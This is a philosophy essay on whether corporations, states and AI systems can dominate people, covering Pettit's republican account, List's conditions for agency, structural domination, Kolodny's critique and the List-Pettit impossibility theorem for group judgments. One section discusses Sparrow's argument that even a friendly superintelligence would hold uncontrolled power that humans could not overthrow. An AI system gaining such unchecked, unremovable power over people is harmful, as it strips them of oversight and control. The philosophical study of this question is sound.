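# Whether corporations, states and AI systems can dominate people: the agency conditions

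## Domination, agency and why the question arises

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when another has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a slave's dependence on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Its opposite was the status of the *liber*, or free person, whose freedom to make a standard range of choices was protected by law, whatever other people wished. Philosophers who build on this tradition are called republicans or neo-republicans (no connection with the American party), and they hold that political freedom is the absence of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) lists the cases that theorists commonly expect an account of domination to explain: slavers over the enslaved, tyrants over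 their subjects, and men over women in patriarchal societies.

In all of these cases a human being holds the power. But people also live under the power of companies and governments, and computer systems now make some decisions that officials and managers used to make. Whether a company, a state or a machine can dominate anyone in the republican sense depends on what properties a dominator must have.

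### Pettit's definition

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines domination this way: someone dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in some of the choices open to the other. Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* calls this definition seminal.

Pettit (2026) defines interfering in a person's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose someone is deciding whether to send a newspaper a letter criticising the government. A censor who stops the paper from printing letters removes the option. An employer who will sack the writer for sending it replaces the option, because sending the letter and losing one's job is a different option from simply sending it. A colleague who falsely says that the paper no longer takes letters misrepresents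 the option but leaves it in place.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, without the suggestion of caprice or unfairness it carries in ordinary speech. A power is arbitrary if nothing checks it, so that its holder may use it or not at pleasure. He therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, and complains that critics who confuse the two wrongly think the republican definition contains a moral judgement. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a fuller definition from Arnold and Harris, for whom power is arbitrary insofar as no effective rules or procedures reliably give the person under it control over its use. Pettit later calls such power "uncontrolled". Whether a power is arbitrary depends on who controls the check on it. A ruler's conscience may restrain him, but it gives his subjects no control over how he uses his power.

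The definition also refers to *some* choices, and Pettit considers some dominated choices more serious than others. He describes a person, rather than just a particular choice, as dominated only when the power extends to the basic liberties, which are roughly the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. Domination also comes in degrees, since a power may be more or less burdensome to use, may last for a minute or a lifetime, and may extend to heavy penalties or only light ones.

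### Power that nobody uses

This view differs from its rivals in claiming that an unused power is enough for domination. The standard example is a slave whose master is fond of him, never gives a harsh order and lets him spend his days as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but according to Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Roman republicans held that he remains in a relation of *dominatio* and is unfree in his choices, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master is willing to let him. Pettit's two modern parallels are a husband whose law or culture grants him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer, whether an individual or a company, that may dismiss staff at will. The husband or employer may be indulgent, and may even wish not to have this power, but the wife and the worker still depend on the other's continued goodwill.

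Unlike Pettit, Isaiah Berlin held that people lose freedom only when someone actually interferes with them. Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of doors that are all open, not just the one the chooser pushes. Pettit keeps this picture but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. On Berlin's official view, the doorkeeper doesn't reduce the chooser's freedom until he shuts a door, but Pettit thinks his power to shut them already does.

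Defenders of the older view reply that people under such a power are less free even when nothing happens to them, because interference is always more probable than it would be without the power. Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes this reply from Ian Carter. It covers most real masters, since nobody should rely on their kindness. But it reaches the republican verdict for a different reason, and the two accounts disagree if a master's kindness is certain. The probability of interference would then be zero, so Carter would find no loss of freedom, while Pettit would still see a slave. This hypothetical case comes up again below, with a machine as the master.

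Counting unused power as domination also creates a problem. Any strong stranger on an empty street briefly has the capacity to rob a passer-by. Pettit accepts that a mugger's control is domination of a sort, but distinguishes control that rests on a passing opportunity from control that rests on a lasting inequality. Gädeke finds the idea of a mere capacity ambiguous. On one reading, it covers far too much to describe domination as a social fact, and on the other, it returns to a concern with actual interference. Her objection concerns how large and how settled a power has to be, and leaves open what sort of thing can hold one.

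### What an agent is

Pettit's 1997 definition of domination refers to the dominator only as "someone". His newer wording is "another agent, individual or collective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-republicans usually hold that only something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can dominate.

A precise account of that ability comes from the philosopher Christian List, who has worked with Pettit on the agency of groups. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls an entity an intentional agent if it meets three conditions:

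- it has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (the counterpart of beliefs);
- it has motivational states, which encode how it would have things be (the counterpart of desires or goals);
- it has a capacity to act on its environment because of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire together explain why he goes, and neither would alone. Human beings also have hopes, fears, moods and much else, but List requires none of these for agency. He doesn't require consciousness either, which he discusses separately as a possible ground for a stronger moral status. On his account, animals, robots and organised collectives can all meet the conditions.

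An agent's beliefs and desires must also be broadly coherent. List remarks that, to function well, group agents and AI systems must satisfy certain conditions of rationality as whole entities and revise their beliefs as new information comes in. Suppose a man believes both that the tea is in the kitchen and that it is not, or wants tea but reliably walks away from wherever he believes it to be. His beliefs and desires would then explain nothing about where he goes. The requirement is modest, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs and remain agents. It excludes only disorder so thorough that no pattern of beliefs and goals fits the behaviour.

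List and Pettit introduce agency in *Group Agency* (2011) with an example that shows how little it requires, a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table. The robot moves to wherever a cylinder has fallen. A mechanical arm that sweeps through the same arc every ten seconds might also lift a cylinder in its path, but it would sweep the same way over an empty table. We can say that the robot has a goal because its different movements all produce the same result, a cylinder standing up. We can also say that it represents the cylinders, because it could not find them unless something inside it varied with their positions. Since this representation and the goal jointly steer the robot's movements, "agent" is the right word for it, and "mechanism" alone would leave out what makes its behaviour predictable.

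The cylinder-lifting robot dominates nobody, because it has no power over any person's choices and no record of people at all. The second lack matters because Pettit's 2026 paper requires a dominator to be aware of its power. Someone who did not know that they could interfere in another's choices would have a material power of interfering but not, in Pettit's words, "a power of interference, period". The victim need not know about the power, and may learn only years later that a certain person could have ruined them. The robot's kind of agency is therefore at most a necessary condition for domination, and a dominator also needs some beliefs about its own position.

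### Harm, power and domination

Harm, power and domination are different relations, though ordinary speech tends to blur them. A hurricane that flattens a town harms the townspeople and removes many of their choices, but it has no beliefs or goals. List uses this example to argue that a shortage of people to blame is no reason to blame the hurricane. An employer who may dismiss a worker only on legally specified grounds, and whose decision the worker can contest before a tribunal, has real power over the worker, since dismissal may follow, but the rules give the worker part of the control. An employer who may dismiss the same worker at will, for a political remark or for no reason, dominates the worker even in a year when nobody loses a job.

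The employer in the last case may well be a corporation, so republicans have never been able to limit their subject to individual human beings. Pettit's definitions simply include collective agents. A corporation can be a master if it is an intentional agent in its own right, but if it is only a name for many people, the master has to be one or more of them.

List also distinguishes moral agents from other intentional agents. A *moral* agent is an intentional agent that can make normative judgements about its choices, such as whether they are right or permissible, and respond to those judgements appropriately. Adult humans normally can. A cat stalking a bird is an intentional agent but not a moral one, and the same is true of the cylinder robot. List holds that some well-organised corporations qualify as moral agents, since they have procedures for judging what they may do and for acting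 on those judgements. He draws the distinction to identify who is fit to be held responsible, which he thinks also requires that the agent have the relevant information and control over its choice.

However, responsibility and domination are different matters, and the 1997 definition does not mention moral judgement. A master with no conscience would still seem to be a master. But to call something domination is to complain about it, and one may doubt whether it makes sense to complain against a thing that could never understand the complaint. This dispute affects which machines and organisations could count as dominators.

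### The friendly superintelligence

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, for example by answering a question. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that has been given a task and tools, such as a web browser or the means to run programs and send messages. It pursues the task over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Engineers call these systems "agents", but the name does not determine whether they meet List's conditions.

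The argument that has made the matter pressing concerns a more powerful system than any of these, a superintelligence: a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Many people who fear such a system hope to make it friendly. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that friendliness would not be enough, because a friendly superintelligence would still dominate us. Luck lays the argument out in steps, which in slightly condensed form run:

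1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should also want to have no dominator.
3. Anyone who should want to have no dominator should want nothing to exist that has the capacity for arbitrary interference in their choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

In the fourth step, Sparrow returns to the kindly master and says that a benevolent dictator who steps in only for our good is still a dictator. A government that listens to its citizens is compatible with their freedom because they can overthrow it in the last resort. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, even one that consulted us and listened before it acted. He also doubts that a machine built so that it could never want to harm us would be a genuine agent. Finally, he applies Pettit's test of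 whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and concludes that human beings could not stand in that relation to something with so much power over them.

Luck compares the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. People board planes although the worst case is a fatal crash, because the best case is a safe landing and the odds are good. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after some terrible days, people would refuse to board whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right, the best case for superintelligence is like the hijacking, so the odds wouldn't matter to the decision against building it, at least so long as the alternatives are no worse.

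Luck himself is not persuaded that domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. He applies the same argument to a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. The argument then implies that we should not want God to exist, so anyone who does want God to exist, and grants that the two cases are alike, has to give up one of the premises. This is a fair challenge to the claim that domination by a good being is a great evil. But the God in Luck's comparison, which he takes from Richard Swinburne, is by definition an all-knowing and perfectly free agent, so there is no question of whether such a being could have a will for us to depend on.

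With a machine, we have to ask whether it is an agent. Interference in Pettit's sense is something an agent can do or not do "at will", and a system without beliefs or goals has no will. If a superintelligence were such a system, it might still kill everyone, as a large enough asteroid might, and people would have good reason to fear it. But the argument that even a *friendly* superintelligence would dominate people would fail, because a system that has no will and is certain to do no harm does not dominate anyone.

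## Why a dominator is said to need agency, and who denies it

Republicans usually accept that only agents can dominate, and the claim that a machine without a will dominates nobody rests on this rule. Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has written with Pettit, defends the rule in *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Pettit equate being dominated with having a master. The master must be a particular person or a particular group organised to act together.

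Republican writing contains at least three arguments for the rule that a dominator must have agency, and they differ in how much agency they require. The rule could also be just a decision about how to use a word.

### The argument from subjection to a will

The oldest argument comes straight from the Roman picture of the slave and the master:

1. To be dominated is to have one's choices depend on another's will.
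2. Only an agent has a will.
3. So only an agent can dominate.

The first premise is that domination makes a person's options depend on someone else's permission. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke explains Pettit's idea with a gunman who confronts someone choosing between x, y and z. The gunman may leave all three options open, but each becomes "x if he allows it", "y if he allows it" and so on. A river that may flood also makes a farmer's options uncertain, and the farmer may depend on it more than most people depend on any human being. But a river cannot allow or forbid anything, so the farmer's options do not depend on its permission.

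The argument requires fairly little agency. Pettit defines an agent much as List does, and distinguishes two kinds. A plan-making agent can work out what to do in an open range of situations, as a local council does when it looks for ways to reduce dangers to the public. A plan-taking agent has a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations, and only has to recognise which one it is in. His example is a team of lifeguards with set responses to a rip current, a cramp in deep water and a swimmer drifting towards rocks.

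Pettit used to hold that only agents that make plans have a will. In his 2026 paper he sets that assumption aside and says that the lifeguards would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. On this view, a dominator needs goals, representations, awareness of its power and the freedom to use that power or not, but it doesn't need a conscience or general intelligence.

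Narrow agency does limit the matters in which an entity can dominate people. The lifeguards' plans cover only swimming. Pettit uses this limit to answer Simpson (2017), who argued that citizens with enough power to resist their government must also have enough power to dominate any individual among them. Pettit replies that the citizens of a democracy are a plan-taking team with plans for voting governments out and contesting decisions in court, but no plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers act together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no collective power to attack cyclists.

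### The argument from anticipation

Another argument starts from how people behave under a master. Lovett's earlier work made it a precondition of domination that the parties be strategically related, meaning that what one is likely to do depends partly on what the other does. The Encyclopedia also cites Victoria Costa's point that women may avoid men's interference through ingratiation or by keeping out of the way, and that a theory requiring actual interference would count them as undominated. An employee who has seen the boss sack other people may obey without any threat at all. One can build an argument from these observations:

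1. Someone under a master has good reason to guess at the master's wishes and keep him content.
2. This makes sense only if the master notices what the subject does and treats the subject accordingly.
3. So a dominator must represent its subject's conduct and respond to it in the light of its own goals.

A sailor may watch the sky as anxiously as any courtier watches a king, but cannot improve the weather by pleasing it.

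This argument requires a dominator to represent more than the argument from the will does. The dominator must keep track of what particular people do, which the cylinder-lifting robot cannot do. The requirement is otherwise low enough to be met by things that few people would call masters for that reason alone. A guard dog meets it, since an intruder can placate the dog with meat. A program that sorts job applications arguably meets it too, since applicants reword their applications to suit it.

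The first premise also faces a difficulty. Pettit says that people can be dominated without knowing it, and that a courageous person may know it and still show no fear. Both cases fit his test, which is whether people have good *reason* for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. But a slaveholder who ignores flattery and obedience, and punishes his slaves on a whim, gives them no reason to placate him. They still have a master, arguably a worse one. Having reason to placate a master is therefore a common and humiliating effect of domination, but it doesn't follow that every dominator must respond to its subjects.

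### The argument from complaint

People are vulnerable to storms and disease, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy storms and disease dominate them only in a metaphorical sense, because domination is always a complaint against other people. This suggests an argument:

1. To call something domination is to make a complaint.
2. A complaint needs an addressee, someone who can be asked to answer for the situation.
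3. So a dominator must be an agent that can be asked to answer.

On a strict reading, this is the most demanding of the arguments. If the addressee has to understand the complaint and give reasons in reply, then a dominator must have beliefs and goals and also be able to respond to reasons.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent a complaint is addressed to need not be the dominator. Pettit agrees that political complaints are made against agents, for something they did or failed to do, but he adds that the only addressee may be a bystander, such as a state, that can put things right. In one of his examples, a new technology makes workers' hard-earned skills worthless. Perhaps nobody has wronged them, but they can still complain to a state that leaves them without resources. Pettit warns against turning every complaint into an indictment.

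He doesn't offer this as a reason to give up the agency requirement, but it removes one argument for it. If a wife can take her complaint about marriage law to the legislature, someone could also take a complaint there about a dominator without a mind, if such a thing existed. *Who Should Fight Domination?* also separates responsibility for ending domination from having dominating power. It holds that dominators, the people they dominate and the third parties whose conduct sustains the relationship all share a political responsibility to undermine it, which is distinct from moral responsibility for what each of them does. Mere bystanders have a more limited duty to help.

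The case for the agency requirement therefore rests mainly on the argument from the will. Its second premise, that only agents have wills, is hard to deny, and critics instead reject the first.

### Labour republicans and the market

In 1886 a writer in the *Journal of United Labor* complained that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master", because a privileged few owned the land and tools. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls the movement behind such complaints labour republicanism, and describes what it opposed as structural domination.

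A worker between jobs illustrates the argument. No employer can yet order her about or dismiss her, but every job on offer would put her under a boss with uncontrolled power. Because she has no land, tools or savings, she can refuse any particular boss but not all of them. She is unfree before she takes a job, so her lack of freedom cannot consist in her vulnerability to an employer she doesn't have. Labour republicans conclude that the distribution of property, together with the laws that maintain it, already dominates her.

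Alexander Bryan, in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (2023), considers Gourevitch's version of this claim underdeveloped. He contrasts the claim with the view of Robert Taylor, who thinks that competitive labour markets can prevent domination. If workers have a wide enough choice of employers and can leave easily, an employer who tries to exploit them will lose them, and no agent can impose its will on another. Taylor's argument works well against the power of each employer, but less well against the complaint of 1886, since a worker who can change bosses every week may still need to have one.

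William Clare Roberts finds a broader argument in Marx, in which market forces take the master's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two points of likeness. First, a slave's view of what is best to do counts for little because the master's will overrides it, and a producer's view of what is best to make counts for little because competitors will drive out anyone who doesn't make what is most profitable. Second, neither has any means of contesting the arrangement. A baker can challenge rivals by selling better or cheaper bread, but doing so only keeps the market going. If Roberts is right, the market dominates employers as well as workers, since a factory owner who ignores profit will soon lose the factory.

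A market resembles a master to the people subject to it. Prices change in response to what they do, and they spend much of their time trying to anticipate those changes. But unlike a master, a market cannot give them permission to act otherwise. Whether the resemblance is enough for the market to count as dominating them depends on whether domination is defined by the condition of the person subjected to it or by what the power-holder is able to do.

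### Unequal status

Gädeke and the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan both start from the condition of the dominated person. They see domination as a denial of equal standing, which laws and social norms can cause without any particular master.

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke imagines a society in which people treat a woman's refusal of sex as part of flirting, and courts hardly ever convict rapists. One woman avoids men by working on a helpdesk for women and living in a women's community, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. As Gädeke reports Pettit's view, this woman is at risk of domination but does not suffer it, because the sexist norms only "facilitate" domination by men. Gädeke thinks the woman has already lost something, because wherever she goes, other people have settled what her words and her body mean, and she has no authority to dispute it. Gädeke supports this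 with Pettit's own remark, from 2002, that the great evil of domination is that it deprives people of their standing among others. Gädeke calls the woman's condition systemic domination, as distinct from interpersonal domination, in which a particular person holds the power.

On this account, not every set of norms dominates. The rules of a language constrain everyone who speaks it, but they don't normally empower one group at another's expense, and every speaker has some part in changing them.

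Gädeke says that systemic domination is not "agent-less", and she denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting within it. In her view, the domination comes from countless people who repeat the norms in daily life, whom she calls peripheral agents. None of them individually dominates the woman, but all of them help to keep her in her position.

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further and rejects what he calls the dyadic conception, on which domination is a relation between two parties such as a master and a slave. In his view the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. According to the Encyclopedia, he also denies that individuals as such ever dominate. He says that chattel slavery would have been "mere force", and so not domination, if nobody had ever regarded the slavers' power as in any way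 legitimate. A serious problem with this view is that it implies that a gang who held people captive for life, and whom everyone recognised as criminals, would not dominate their captives.

### Whether structures dominate or only help

Republicans usually reply that structural theorists mistake the source of a power for its holder. Hasan calls this the facilitation view. Slave law lets one person own another, but it is the owner who can give orders. In Lovett's example, a few slaveholders on an island repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may be hungry and badly hurt, but Lovett says that nobody now dominates them. Republicans treat ideology the same way. Václav Havel described a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who put the regime's slogans in his shop window and so helped to extend its power. A structural theorist may see the ideology itself as acting through the grocer, while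 a republican holds that officials dominate people by using the ideology and people like the grocer.

Nicholas Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), makes this reply more precise. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to lift her out, though he could do it easily. If anyone might have fallen in, and he would have treated a man in the same way, his domination of her is merely interpersonal. If instead someone has been pushing only women into pits, his domination of her is structural, because a third party, whom Vrousalis calls a regulator, has set it up. A regulator can be an agent, a social role or a norm that people have internalised. Vrousalis writes that people who say structures dominate "confuse grounds with subjects", because something can confer a power without having it. A cathedral's roof, for example, may give the walls their power to support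 one another without having that power itself.

His own position still differs from Pettit's. He agrees with Gädeke that a woman in a patriarchal society remains dominated even if she avoids all dealings with men. He also holds that capitalists collectively dominate workers without acting jointly or sharing any intention, so he doesn't have to treat the capitalist class as a single agent. *The Capitalist Cage*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, adds that people may hold an unjust power without being to blame for holding it.

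Hasan objects that if social structures merely supply the means, as the facilitation view holds, then the law does for a slaver what a gun does for a bandit. Each has an uncontrolled power to interfere, and on this theory there is no essential difference between them. The Encyclopedia strengthens the objection with a variation on Gädeke's mugger, in which a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaver. During the robbery he has the greater power, yet it would be odd to call him simply the dominator when the law still treats him as property.

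I don't think this defeats the facilitation view.

Pettit can say that the escaped man dominates the slaver for a few minutes, while anyone who may lawfully seize the escaped man dominates him for as long as he stays in the country. On this account, the two cases differ in who holds the power, how long it lasts and how much of the dominated person's life it covers, but not in kind. Hasan's answer will persuade only someone who is already sure that they do differ in kind.

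The disagreement is more theoretical than practical. Pettit also wants the state to reform laws and norms that expose people to domination, and he calls failure to do so structural injustice. He and Gädeke disagree about whether the woman who avoids men is already unfree or only in danger of becoming so.

### What each view implies for AI systems

If only agents can dominate, an AI system must meet the conditions for agency to dominate anyone. Otherwise, only the people or organisations that use it can dominate anyone through it.

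If structures can dominate, an AI system can be part of domination without being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouses where software assigns the work and penalises slow workers, who typically cannot contest its decisions. Someone who follows Hasan could treat such software much like labour law, as one component of an institution that dominates the workforce, whether or not the software had beliefs or goals.

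Vrousalis's account allows something similar, but he doesn't count everything that helps to cause domination as a regulator. Someone who trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist leader may help patriarchy to survive without regulating it. A regulator's act must at least express the power relation, and those who perform it must in principle be able to interpret it as a move with institutional meaning. A simple scheduling program could not interpret its acts this way. But roles can be regulators too, and the role of supervisor remains whether a person or a program fills it.

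A superintelligence is harder for structural theorists to accommodate. Gädeke sets aside the case of a deity or an alien powerful enough to control human beings without any support from human norms and practices. She regards status, and therefore domination, as a social practice between humans. The superintelligence that worries Sparrow looks much like her alien, at least once it no longer needs human cooperation. And if nobody regarded its rule as legitimate, Hasan's remark about slavery suggests that it would be mere force. So the structural accounts apply most easily to ordinary software inside human institutions, while the argument from the will applies directly to an independent machine, if it has a will.

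### Kolodny's challenge

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that subjection to a will is what people object to. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit's 2026 paper answers, he argues that the underlying complaint is about inferiority, and that everyone has a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He calls this inferior position subordination, and suggests that our dislike of it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness.

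Subordination is broader than domination because it can also arise from having less influence than other people over third parties, or from receiving less regard for no good reason. But it is also narrower, because it requires that the stronger party use or welcome the power, or that the weaker party submit to it with fear or gratitude. Kolodny also thinks an inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when something tempers it, for instance when it is brief or easy to escape.

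Most importantly for companies and machines, Kolodny holds that only individual, natural persons can stand in this relation. He accepts that republicans place no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate, and that it may belong to "a collective or artificial person". But he says it makes little sense to call anyone the equal or inferior of such a person, and he calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. "Artificial person" is a traditional term for a body such as a corporation or a state, and Pettit treats the passage as being about collectives. But Kolodny's restriction to natural persons would also exclude an AI system.

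People can still have a complaint against a state. Kolodny remarks that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and citizens can object to being beneath the officials who make its decisions. If his view were extended to companies and AI systems, the complaint would be against a company's managers or owners, or against whoever controlled the AI system. If nobody controlled the system, people would have no complaint of inferiority, even if they had much to fear from it. Kolodny grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, but considers inferiority the more obvious evil.

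Pettit concedes that a collective cannot be anyone's superior in Kolodny's sense, but defends domination as a separate complaint. Kolodny claims that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit replies that a master or a despot is, by etymology and in common usage, someone who has power over others. The master's higher rank usually follows once everyone knows about that power. The standard examples, slavery and caste, don't settle which complaint is more basic. Pettit cites Jake Zuehl's observation that they are wrong for many reasons at once, so each side can find its own complaint in them.

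Kolodny also objects that domination, as republicans define it, would be inescapable. If any will can dominate, and the mere possibility of interference is enough, then everyone is dominated by every group that might form against them. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, that agent dominates them, whether or not interference is likely. If it is only possible *that* an agent with such a power will come into being, this is a reason for concern only in proportion to its probability. On this distinction, a superintelligence that nobody has built does not dominate anyone, although the prospect of one may be a good reason for alarm.

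Pettit's strongest example against Kolodny is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over his wife. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit, so she would be partly to blame if she didn't. Pettit thinks neither change of attitude would free her from domination, since Torvald would keep his legal power.

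## How corporations and states come to have beliefs, goals and power of their own

Whether a company can be a worker's master depends on whether the company is an agent. List thinks that firms, courts, universities, churches and states can be agents in their own right, in addition to their individual members. Philosophers call this view group-agent realism. Realists accept that a company is nothing more than people organised in a certain way, but claim that people organised in that way can together meet the conditions for agency.

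### What a firm's beliefs and goals consist of

Suppose a delivery company's files record that a driver has had two warnings. A new manager who has never met the driver reads the file, accepts the warnings as fact and issues a third. The file and the staff's habit of relying on it function for the company as a belief does for a person, because together they represent how things are and guide what the company does. The board's targets for profit and punctuality function as desires, and the staff who sign letters and contracts on the company's behalf carry out its actions.

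The philosopher Lars Moen, who rejects group-agent realism, explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) that realists are functionalists. They think that a state of a system is a belief or a desire because of what it does within that system, whatever the system is made of. On this theory, a paper file and a pattern of neurons can have the same function.

The group must also be rational enough for its beliefs and goals to explain its behaviour. According to List and Pettit's *Group Agency*, a group's beliefs must mostly fit the facts, which it learns through its members. Its attitudes must also fit one another, and somebody must act for the group when those attitudes call for action. Pettit (2023) adds that members have to authorise a voice for the group and construct what the voice says. Constructing it is difficult because a group that merely repeats what most of its members think may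 contradict itself.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a political party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending. If a majority votes against that, the party can't keep all its promises without borrowing, even though every member may have had an affordable plan all along.

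### Three managers and a dismissal

The same thing can happen in a single meeting. Suppose a company asks three managers whether to dismiss a worker. All three agree that they should dismiss her if, and only if, she broke a certain rule and breaking it warrants dismissal. They vote like this:

| | Did she break the rule? | Does such a breach warrant dismissal? | Dismiss her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
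| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent. The second thinks the worker broke the rule but that sacking her would be too harsh. The third thinks the offence would be serious enough but doesn't believe she committed it. Yet if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that she broke the rule, that breaking it warrants dismissal, and that she should stay. This happens because each premise has two supporters, but only the first manager accepts both.

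The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in the case of three judges deciding whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant breached it, and so whether he was liable. Lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit point out that it can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises, and give a starker example. Three employees who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so a majority of two accepts each premise, yet all three vote against the sacrifice.

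### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can solve it for every combination of views if it also treats members and questions even-handedly. They define a rational set of judgments as one that meets three standards. It is *complete* if, for every proposition under discussion, it includes either the proposition or its negation. It is *consistent* if it never includes both. It is *deductively closed* if it includes every proposition under discussion that follows from the others it includes. They assume that each member's own judgments meet all three standards, and ask for a rule that turns any such judgments into group judgments that meet them too. The rule must satisfy these conditions:

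- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if members swap their judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or reject both.

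Under the theorem, no rule both satisfies all three conditions and always yields complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgments. This applies to any group with at least two members and an agenda that includes two independent propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

The managers' votes prove it for a group of three. Let P be that the worker broke the rule and Q that such a breach warrants dismissal, so dismissing her means accepting "P and Q". Two managers accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, propositions with the same number of supporters must receive the same verdict, so the company accepts all three or rejects all three. If it accepts them, it must also accept "P and Q" by deductive closure, which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, and therefore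 P, which it has rejected.

Larger odd-numbered groups face the same difficulty, because adding pairs of members with opposite views leaves the balance unchanged. In an even-numbered group, equal numbers of members may accept and reject "P and Q". Under the rule, the group must then accept both "P and Q" and its negation, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

The result also holds for rules other than majority voting. Rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and even a rule that lets the minority win, satisfy all three conditions, so each must sometimes fail to produce rational group judgments.

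### Ways out

Real companies and courts do reach coherent decisions, so they must give up at least one of the theorem's requirements. They can give up universal domain if their members' disagreements follow a simple pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that an odd-numbered group can reach coherent decisions by majority voting if its members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Suppose the third manager came to think that the breach would be too minor anyway. The three would then line up from severe to lenient, and the middle manager's views would win every vote. But an employer can't count on its staff's disagreements following this pattern.

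A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide. List and Pettit suggest that company directors often have some such authority, though shareholders may revolt. But if one person's authority were complete, the company's opinions would be hers, and there would be little reason to regard the company as a separate agent.

Giving up completeness means leaving some questions open. With *k* questions to settle, the group avoids contradiction if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The three managers have three questions, so any judgment would need the support of more than two-thirds of them, which means all three. They are not unanimous on any of the questions, so the company would have no view about the worker. If the group instead tolerated contradictions, or refused to draw the consequences of what it had accepted, List and Pettit think its judgments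 would be so irrational that they could hardly guide action.

The remaining option is to relax systematicity by giving some questions priority and letting the answers to those determine the rest. If the company decides by the premises, it counts the votes on whether the worker broke the rule and whether the breach warrants dismissal, and then draws the conclusion. Both premises pass, so it dismisses her, although two of the three managers would keep her. By the same procedure, the employee-owned firm gives up a pay rise that all its owners voted to keep.

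The company could instead count only the votes on dismissal. The worker would stay, but the company would then have to reject at least one premise to be consistent, and the votes don't determine which. It also isn't always obvious which questions should come first. A manager who feels sure that the worker should stay may infer that the offence can't have been so serious, treating as a conclusion what another manager treats as a premise.

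Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents form. Pettit claims that people form one by undertaking to reason together at the collective level, but such an undertaking seems to require a collective that is already an agent. A natural answer is that the founders take the first step as individuals. List allows that people can act jointly without forming a group agent, so several founders could jointly adopt a charter and a voting procedure, and the new agent would exist once its members reliably followed them.

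### What a group's view depends on

The premise-based company gets all its opinions from its managers, but nobody can work out its view on dismissal from their views on dismissal alone. If the third manager had agreed with the second about everything, the vote on dismissal would still be two to one against, but a majority would also reject the claim that the breach warrants dismissal, so the company would keep the worker instead of dismissing them.

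A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken as a whole, but not issue by issue. They also depend on the procedure. Two companies with identical managers and identical votes may decide differently if one derives its decision from the votes on the premises and the other from the votes on the conclusion. Realists see this as a kind of independence, because the company can come to hold, and act on, a judgment that few or none of its members hold.

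### List's argument from explanation

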